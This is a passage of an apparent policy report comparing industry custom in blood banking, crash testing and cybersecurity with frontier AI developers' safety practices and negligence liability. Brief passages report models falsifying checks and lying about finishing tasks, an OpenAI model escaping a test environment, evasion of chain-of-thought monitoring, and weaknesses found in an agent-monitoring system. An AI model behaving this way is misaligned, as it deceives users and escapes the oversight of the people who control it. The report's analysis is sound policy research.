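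Quintana had stronger evidence than the Osborns on two points. Plasma centres were already asking donors stricter questions, so she could show that part of the wider industry had found them workable. As with the tugs and their radios, much depended on which businesses the court counted as the industry, and the trial judge had let the jurors decide whether blood banks and plasma centres were one industry or two. Quintana could also show that the missing precaution would probably have worked. The donor, whose identity stayed secret, said under oath that he would have answered yes to at least one of six screening questions, which included whether he had had sex with a man since 1978.

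At the second trial the jury awarded $8 million, according to a Reuters report in The Independent, *4m pounds award for dead woman* (1992). Quintana had died the day before, and nobody had told the jurors. The law review article *Transfusion-Related AIDS Liability* puts the award at over $6 million and treats the case as a sign that blood banks were losing the protection courts had once given them.

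A third group of lawsuits targeted the association that had helped to write the common standard. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a New Jersey jury found the association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and 30 per cent responsible for a patient's infection. The state's Supreme Court upheld its liability. Courts in New York and Louisiana followed that decision, but a California court refused to, as the law firm Reed Smith (2000) explained in a note to clients. Liability of this kind falls on the trade bodies whose recommendations lead to uniform practice in an industry. It could make them more careful about what they recommend, or less willing to recommend anything.

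The blood banks failed together and then cited industry custom as their defence, but this does not show that the defence caused the failure. Osborn's trial, reportedly the first in the country to end with a blood bank liable for transmitting AIDS, took place in November 1988, more than five years after the decisions at issue. In a future crisis, though, the California rule would still protect a blood bank that omitted a useful test if every other bank omitted it too, while the Colorado rule would not.

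### Designing cars for a shared crash test

Crash testing produced uniformity with little help from courts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has run a frontal test since 1995 in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 virtually every new car earned a good rating. But the IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only the car's front corner hits the other vehicle or object. Such an impact can miss the main structure that absorbs the energy.

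The Institute therefore added a small overlap test on the driver's side in 2012. Carmakers responded by strengthening the passenger compartment, and some extended the bumper or lengthened the side airbags (IIHS, 2017). Thirteen carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

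The Institute had tested the driver's side first because every car has a driver but not every car has a passenger. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side at 40 miles an hour. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating, while the rest ranged from poor to acceptable. Some carmakers had apparently strengthened the side that the Institute tested and done little to the other.

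The Institute began rating the passenger side in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top safety award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. The comparison with the small SUVs is rough because these were different cars, but carmakers could evidently protect both sides once the Institute rated both.

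This pattern came from market pressure, not liability or regulation. The Institute has no legal power over carmakers, which redesigned their cars because its ratings and awards influence buyers. The federal government's own test was a head-on crash, which was easier to pass than the small overlap test. The carmakers' passenger-side results still differed widely, but the companies shared a reason to neglect whatever the Institute's test did not measure.

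The shared test still saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that drivers of cars with a good small overlap rating are 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the buyers of these cars. Even so, a shared test can raise overall safety while creating a shared blind spot, and the remedy in this case was to change the test rather than abandon it.

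The Institute could do this because it had learned from records of real crashes how people were dying in cars that passed. It was also independent of the carmakers and free to add a test they had not prepared for. Frontier developers resemble carmakers before 2016 to the extent that they tune their models against tests they know in advance. An outside tester that varied its attacks could find weaknesses the developers had neglected, though it would need to know roughly where to look.

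### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon program, which watches for signs of an attack. The file made Falcon try to read a twenty-first piece of data when there were only twenty. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices failed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

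One explanation for the damage is that compliance rules had steered large organisations towards the same few products. Several rules do push them towards this type of software. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card data to protect most of their systems against malicious software. A 2021 executive order told American federal agencies to adopt tools like Falcon, and insurers often ask about such tools before selling cyber insurance. A security manager who has to show compliance has a good reason to buy a well-known product that an auditor will recognise.

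The objection is that these rules describe a type of protection without naming a supplier, so an organisation could satisfy them with one of CrowdStrike's competitors, including Microsoft. Customers may have chosen Falcon because they thought it was the best, or because one supplier is easier to manage than several. The design of the software also explains much of the harm. A similar error in a program running outside the kernel would probably have stopped only that program, and a gradual release would have exposed the fault after a small number of crashes.

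The claim that compliance and insurance requirements made organisations choose CrowdStrike in particular therefore remains unproven. Testing it would require comparing the company's market share among organisations that face these requirements with its share among similar organisations that do not. The weaker claim that the requirements enlarged the market for programs with deep access to the computer is more plausible.

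The outage also came from a shared supplier rather than from competitors copying one another. Two AI developers could train their models differently and still fail on the same day if both bought their message filters from the same company.

### Engineers and the fear of claims

There is little direct evidence on whether fear of lawsuits leads engineers to over-design, or to follow published codes against their own judgement, and little research comparable to Frakes's before-and-after studies of doctors. The question is also harder to study in engineering. Building codes and many other technical standards have the force of law, so an engineer who follows one may simply be obeying the law. Extra strength in a bridge might reflect fear of a claim or sensible doubt about the loads it will carry.

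Researchers could usefully ask engineers whether they had ever rejected a design because it departed from the usual one, even though they thought it was safer, and then compare answers from places with different liability rules. Without that comparison, a survey would mostly measure how worried engineers say they are. The research on caesareans showed that interviews can suggest a larger role for liability than comparisons between states do.

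The blood industry's internal memos are some of the better evidence on motives outside medical practice, because their writers did not expect the public to read them. The memos mention legal authorities, but more of their content is about donors, costs, competitors and the CDC's reputation.

The table treats clotting concentrate separately from whole blood, because the plasma companies and the blood banks shared different weaknesses.

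| Case | Source of uniformity | Shared weakness | How it came to light | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood banks, 1983–85 | Joint recommendations, fear of shortages and a regulator that sought consensus; liability played a minor and uncertain part | No surrogate test and, at most banks, no direct questions about sexual behaviour | Transfusion patients developed AIDS | The HIV test of March 1985 |
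| Clotting concentrate, to 1984 | Common production methods and little pressure from doctors or government to improve them | Large pools of plasma without heat treatment | Haemophiliacs developed AIDS | Heat treatment in 1983 and 1984, then the HIV test |
| Small overlap crashes, 2012–17 | Competition for ratings in a shared test | Weaker protection on the passenger side in many models | The Institute tested the other side | A passenger-side rating, which the top award required |
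| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Many large organisations used one supplier; the influence of compliance and insurance rules is disputed | One faulty file could crash every Windows machine that loaded it | The machines crashed | CrowdStrike withdrew the file and technicians repaired the machines; the company then promised staged releases |

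## How would courts judge a frontier developer's safety practices?

The older cases involved tug owners and blood banks, whose industries had many members and settled practices. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and their practices can change within months. A court would still treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but it would have trouble establishing what precautions the other developers took and when.

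### Why negligence is likely to govern

Negligence law covers more of what developers do than the alternatives do. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can be negligent in how it uses a model internally, protects the weights from theft, or gives them away. Product liability usually depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover many of these cases.

Courts are also unlikely to treat AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. They have generally refused to impose strict liability for such activities on companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. The American Law Institute's current Restatement also excludes any activity in common usage from this category, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build them.

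Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is both the more likely rule and the better one. A strictly liable developer would pay for every injury its model caused, even though other people enjoyed much of the model's benefits. If it had to pay whenever somebody misused an answer about safe doses of an ordinary medicine, it would train its model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

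Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence concerns the precautions a company takes, not its decision to do something dangerous. If nobody can predict how a new model will misbehave, no court can name the precaution its developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do hold companies negligent for marketing something too dangerous to sell, as Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said of medicines in 2014. Courts sometimes stop juries from second-guessing risks that society accepts, such as taking a longer drive for the view, but Ramakrishnan sees no sign that society accepts the release of dangerous AI systems.

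The developers' court filings support this reply. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, so the parties are already arguing about what precautions were reasonable, and custom is evidence on that question.

### Training, testing, release and internal use

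A developer can fall short of reasonable care at any stage of its work. In training, for example, it may accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in which companies described models that falsified checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. METR inferred that the companies' training methods had encouraged this. A company that noticed the problem and carried on would give an injured person evidence that it knew of the danger, even if its competitors were doing the same.

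Testing before release cannot reveal everything a model can do. Users often get much better performance after release by connecting the model to other software or training it a little more. A jury would therefore have to decide whether the company tried hard enough to find the dangers, without assuming that it should have found them all.

The injured person would also have to show that the missing tests would have made a difference, for example by leading the company to delay the release or add a safeguard. Weil thinks this will defeat many claims, since nobody can trace a harmful answer back to a test that never took place. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof required when the usual rules would shut out a category of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer leaves out a warning, for instance, some courts presume that the customer would have heeded it.

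Relaxing the requirement to prove causation would hurt developers with unusual methods. If a court presumed that a customary safeguard would have worked, it would be much harder for Birch to argue that message filters would not have stopped the attack.

A jury can also judge how a company releases a model. Most frontier developers keep the weights and sell access. Publishing the weights gives up control over the safeguards, though it also lets outside researchers study the model more closely. Some companies release their strongest models in stages. Anthropic, for example, gave one first to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure. A competitor that released an equally capable model to everyone at once would have to explain why it had not staged its release.

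Publishing weights can also make a company harder to sue. A company that hosts its model can keep logs of what users asked, but the victims of an attack may never learn which downloadable model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan calls this a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find the decision to publish the weights unreasonable.

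Companies also use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own research. The escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026 shows that internal use can injure outsiders. Custom is especially hard to establish for internal use because much of it is out of public view. Much of the evidence would have to come from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents.

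In lawsuits over car designs, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car model's overall fatality rate. Ramakrishnan thinks they can judge AI developers in the same way, which would not require jurors to understand how a neural network reaches its answers.

### The first lawsuits

Early cases have only partly tested these ideas. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed a teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan sees this as an early sign that plaintiffs in such cases will find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. But *Garcia* was among the cases the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury compared Character.AI's precautions with those of its competitors.

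In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the family of Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the teenager's suicide. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the complaint, the family accuses OpenAI of moving up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day, and of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week to do it. The family also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model by attacking it. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health," and had published the results.

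The Raines' allegations concern how much testing OpenAI did and whether it followed its own procedures, not whether it used an unusual safety technique. Several later complaints against OpenAI also allege rushed testing. If these cases are typical, developers have more reason to worry about haste and ignored warnings than about using different methods from their competitors.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new negligence cases against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company that same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated their complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described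 the families as still learning whether the company could be held legally responsible.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to reach different answers on AI liability, as they have on gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. A developer that offers one model nationwide would then have to plan for the strictest state. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that most viable claims settle and that the rest can take years to reach judgment. Developers' lawyers may therefore, for some time, have to learn from complaints, early rulings and settlements rather than verdicts.

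In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a narrower kind of AI. In 2019, a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had run off the end of a road and killed a young woman while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The jurors heard evidence about an industry standard, but it is unclear from the verdict how much weight they gave it. They were also deciding a claim about the car's design and warnings, not a negligence claim, so the case is only a rough guide to how a jury would treat a chatbot's developer.

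### What is the custom among five companies?

With only five companies, three are enough to form a majority, and one company changing its practice shifts the share by 20 percentage points. Courts would also have to decide who belongs to the industry, as they did with the tugs and the blood banks. One possible boundary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a frontier AI bill, includes any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A court that also counted smaller developers might find a different custom.

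Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warned in RAND's 2024 primer on AI liability that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. This is a more demanding comparison than customary practice because it measures a developer against the best companies rather than most of them. A jury can easily ask why a defendant did not do what a competitor did when the industry has only five companies, whereas the best company among hundreds may be an outlier.

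Ramakrishnan reports that some frontier developers devote significant resources to preventing deceptive behaviour in models they use internally, and suggests that others may not. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could judge a developer against the firms that took the better precaution.

Written standards would help a court find a custom, but Choi thought the early AI standards were too vague to produce consensus. The best known, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement. NIST also acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure these principles reliably.

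Courts may find it easier to identify unacceptable practices than good ones. Choi notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to list the worst practices in cybersecurity, and wants a similar list for AI. Such a list would leave developers more freedom than a list of recommended techniques, because a company can avoid a bad practice in many ways.

The date on which a court compares a developer's practices with industry custom also matters. A company that publishes a model's weights makes its last important decision on the day of release, but a company that hosts its model keeps making decisions for as long as people use it, so an injured person could argue for the custom on the day of the injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who dies by suicide after receiving dangerous information from a model whose developer had no system for noticing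 signs of distress. Several developers now install such monitoring, so a model that met the custom at launch could fall short of it a year later even if the model hadn't changed.

Jurors will mostly learn about custom from expert witnesses, and the people who know most about it work at the companies or used to. Ramakrishnan observes that many leading independent testers of frontier models are former employees, some of whom probably still own shares in the companies. The testers also depend on the companies for access. An expert willing to tell a jury that all five companies are careless may therefore be hard to find, which would make following custom safer in practice than the evidence rule suggests.

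### When a company's own promises become evidence

A safety framework lets an injured person make a case without relying on industry custom, because a lawyer can compare what the company promised with what it did. Suppose a developer called Alder promises four weeks of outside attack testing before each release but does three. A competitor promises nothing and does one week. Alder has tested for three times as long, but only its lawyers will have to explain a broken promise.

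In their complaint, the Raines compare the months of evaluation OpenAI allegedly planned with the week it allegedly allowed. Breaking a plan does not by itself prove negligence, since the plan may have gone beyond reasonable care. But the plan does suggest that the company recognised a danger and thought the extra precaution worth taking. Developers also publish detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents would matter more in court under one of Ramakrishnan's proposals, which would let jurors infer negligence when a model acts against its developer's specific intentions.

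A developer that follows Och's advice to keep its policies realistic will word them cautiously. It can describe its aims instead of promising a number of weeks, and reserve the right to change its tests. It cannot avoid the problem by having no safety framework, because California and New York require frontier developers to adopt one. This pressure should make frameworks more alike and less specific. It could also protect an unusual technique, since vague wording lets engineers replace one safeguard with another.

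### Liability and the search for new dangers

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that liability discourages developers from looking for new risks and reporting them. Investigating a danger creates documents that may help a victim prove what caused an injury. The documents may also show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can cite the same investigation as evidence of care, but a selfish company might still decide that investigating is too risky.

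Manufacturers of many other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of frontier AI as thin and haphazard. The public therefore relies heavily on AI companies to discover risks that scientists do not yet understand well, such as models that evade human control. Strict liability would not remove the temptation, because evidence of what a company knew would still raise the damages, and evidence about causation would become an even greater legal risk to the company.

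Ramakrishnan predicts this effect from incentives but does not try to measure it. Companies have still disclosed some alarming findings, including OpenAI's report that a model could help novices create biological threats, but nobody can count the investigations that companies decided against.

The same incentive affects unusual safety methods. The best argument for a new safeguard is usually evidence that the common one fails. A developer that collects this evidence while still relying on the common safeguard creates a record that could be used against it in court. If it suspects that its filters miss a certain kind of attack, it has to choose between not investigating, fixing the filters quickly, and holding a document that a plaintiff could use to show it knew about the flaw.

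### Liability terms in pending federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let injured people sue under federal law on principles taken from product liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). If that liability did not depend on fault, industry custom would no longer matter in those cases, but if developers could defend themselves by showing they had been careful, the parties would still argue about what other companies do.

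The Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released as a discussion draft in March 2026, would impose a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes it as a move towards product liability. According to a law firm's summary that Ramakrishnan quotes, the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the duty by making rules. If those rules named particular techniques, they could do more than a jury verdict to make safety methods uniform.

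The RISE Act would offer AI developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer would have to publish its evaluation methods and its model's known failures, among other things, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw. It would lose the protection if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly. The protection would not cover non-professional use. Because the protection depends on disclosure rather than competitors' practices, a developer with an unusual safeguard could qualify as easily as any other. The Act would also give companies a reason to report flaws, at least within the uses it covers.

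Outside assessments could affect negligence cases even if no law creates a new right to sue. The July 2026 text of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, called for licensed assessors to review whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate. A favourable review completed before any accident would be useful evidence for a company whose methods were unfamiliar to a jury.

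The developers have been less specific. In its policy blueprint, one company accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states only this principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

### Following, exceeding or departing

Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers have a useful argument to make to its executives, because matching or exceeding the industry's best practices offers some protection against a ruinous verdict. They could not make that argument under strict liability. The article gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets and a possible accident that would do $200 billion of damage. Three safety programmes reduce the chance of that accident by different amounts. The last two columns of the table add each programme's cost to the expected loss.

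| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the accident | Company's total if always liable | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so if it is always liable, it does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would pay $50 million and owe nothing after an accident, compared with the basic programme's $60 million. But if jurors insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule can therefore give a company reason to do somewhat more than its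 competitors, but it gives too little reason to do vastly more when the damages from an accident could exceed everything the company owns.

Following other developers' practices is a reasonable defence today but an unreliable one, because the industry is small and its leaders may be well ahead of the rest. It also does not answer the accusation in the Raine case that a company rushed its own tests and overruled its own experts. A documented, reasoned departure from common practice is even harder to defend, as Birch would find. An independent review before release would help, as would results from testing the developer's method and the common one against the same attacks.

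A developer can most easily defend its conduct if it uses every safeguard that competitors commonly use, adds some more, and makes only public promises it can keep. Unusual methods fit this strategy if they supplement the common safeguards, but not if they replace them.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislatures would push developers further in this direction. After certain catastrophes, a negligent developer could face extra damages, and its directors could be held personally liable, if it had omitted a specific precaution that even one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the harm. Birch would then have to add message filters, and Alder would have to copy Birch's long-term monitoring. Both would have more layers of protection, and their safeguards would be much more alike.

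## How alike are AI developers' safety practices, and why?

Frontier developers follow similar safety procedures and use several of the same techniques, but they differ widely in how much care they take. They adopted most of the shared procedures before any law required them. Fear of liability may have encouraged companies to keep those procedures, but there is little sign that they adopted them for that reason.

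### How much care each company takes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of how much care the companies take. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

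These differences recently grew, whereas convergence would shrink them. Eight of the nine companies also appeared in the institute's winter 2025 index, and since then one of their grades has risen, four have fallen and three have stayed the same. The best grade among the eight is still a C+, while the worst has dropped from a D- to an F. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had already described the top performers as widening the gap.

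The grades are opinions, and the institute added two indicators between the editions. A secretive company may also take more care than its grade indicates. Still, the spread is far too large for anyone to claim that the whole industry takes equal care.

The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are closer together, which matters if a court counts only them as the industry. All three earned a C+ for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and testing by outsiders.

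### What the safety frameworks share

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each framework contains. The table splits METR's counts between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the other six (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI).

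| Element | All 12 frameworks | 6 Forum members | 6 other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | 6 | 3 |
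| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The members' frameworks contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the others' contain 36. The frameworks also cover similar dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks, but only half cover the automation of AI research.

The frameworks also describe some dangers in similar words. A model reaches Anthropic's 2025 weapons threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's refers to someone with a science or engineering education. But xAI and Magic rely heavily on standard test scores, while most of the others use written descriptions that leave more to judgement. Two companies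 could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

These counts are a year old. Since then, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

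### Which techniques they share

Published frameworks contain little about technical methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as ways of monitoring a released model, but it does not commit the company to a particular design. The leading developers' methods clearly overlap, but nobody appears to have published a study that tracks them over time, so the claim that they are converging is unproven.

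Most leading developers filter messages and train their models to resist jailbreaks, and several are also pursuing newer techniques. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Chain-of-thought monitoring involves checking the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute doubted both techniques because detecting a problem does not prevent it. One of OpenAI's criteria for placing a model in the second of its three tiers for loss of control is that the model can reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

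Other 2026 changes set companies apart. OpenAI tightened containment after one of its models escaped a test environment in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds. It also adopted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

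*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents on how their models should behave, so Microsoft is adopting a familiar format but writing its own contents.

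### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means better prediction. A company would agree not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

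OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) approvingly quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

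On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argued that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

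Both companies want a shared measure but disagree about which one. Kaplan's last objection also points to a risk of uniform methods. If a limit covered only the first stage, every developer would have the same reason to make up the difference in the second, much as carmakers strengthened the side that the crash test measured. Agreement may take some time anyway. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that the industry was discussing at least three proposals for pacing, and stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

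### One evaluator at many companies

METR has been involved in almost every stage of the frameworks' history. It proposed the idea behind them in 2023 and compares the resulting frameworks. Its *Published company policies* offers draft frameworks and help to companies that want to write one. METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the largest models.

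METR staff now work inside more than one company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, and METR staff were the first it named. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

An evaluator with access to several companies could carry good ideas from one to another, but confidentiality limits what it can pass on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR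 can easily use the same testing approach at every company, but it would have much more trouble telling OpenAI how Anthropic's monitoring works. Shared evaluators are therefore likely to make companies' procedures more alike than their safeguards.

### What each cause would predict

Five causes could explain these similarities. The table sets out when each would make practices more alike, and which practices it would affect.

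| Cause | Expected timing | Practices that should become alike |
|---|---|---|
| Common science and staff | Soon after researchers publish a result or change employers | Techniques and tests |
| Commercial pressure | After competitors release models or change their policies | Expensive precautions, which companies would relax together |
| Industry bodies | After companies join | Definitions, tests and documents, mainly among members |
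| Regulation | Around the dates when rules appear or take effect | Whatever the rules mention |
| Liability | After lawsuits and rulings, or earlier if lawyers anticipate them | Records, and precautions that plaintiffs accuse companies of omitting |

### Common science and staff

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback fits the first explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) introduced an influential version developed jointly by researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Jan Leike, has worked at all three companies. The technique was standard well before families began suing AI companies over chatbots.

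Safety frameworks also spread before the law addressed them. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. That August, METR found that the three frameworks it studied shared the main features. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), updated that November, already covers testing a model's full abilities during training and before and after its release. The list of elements that METR (2025) published in March ends with accountability and updating, as does its December list. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and California passed its law that September.

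OpenAI says its 2026 framework draws on METR's original proposal and on industry best practices. Governments also had some influence before the laws, since a company that refused to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit would have looked reckless.

### Commercial pressure and rivals' releases

Competition could explain why four companies weakened their pledges to pause, since a company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Some of the four cited conditions that depend on competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also expressed support for slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

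Some frameworks explicitly tie a developer's safeguards to those of its competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2025 policy, reasoning that its own model would add little to a danger a competitor had already created.

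The way a company defines danger can also let a competitor's release loosen its safety thresholds, though less visibly. METR quotes Meta's policy of basing thresholds on how far AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could already help someone cause that catastrophe, Meta might conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it. OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release does not move the threshold.

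Under these clauses, one careless release can lead several companies to lower their level of care. A court might later treat the lower level as the custom, in which case Gibson's feedback would lower care rather than raise it. But the clauses do not directly affect which techniques a company uses. Competition may even keep companies' techniques different, because companies guard the details of what works, as Anthropic's redactions show.

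### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Hurwitz and Lu note that the Forum's stated top priority is to identify best practices and support safety standards. Its members' frameworks contain nearly all of METR's elements, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

That pattern is weak evidence of the Forum's influence. Its members are among the largest American developers, with big safety teams and several of the earliest frameworks, so they would probably resemble one another even without the Forum. The Forum was only two months old when Anthropic published the first framework.

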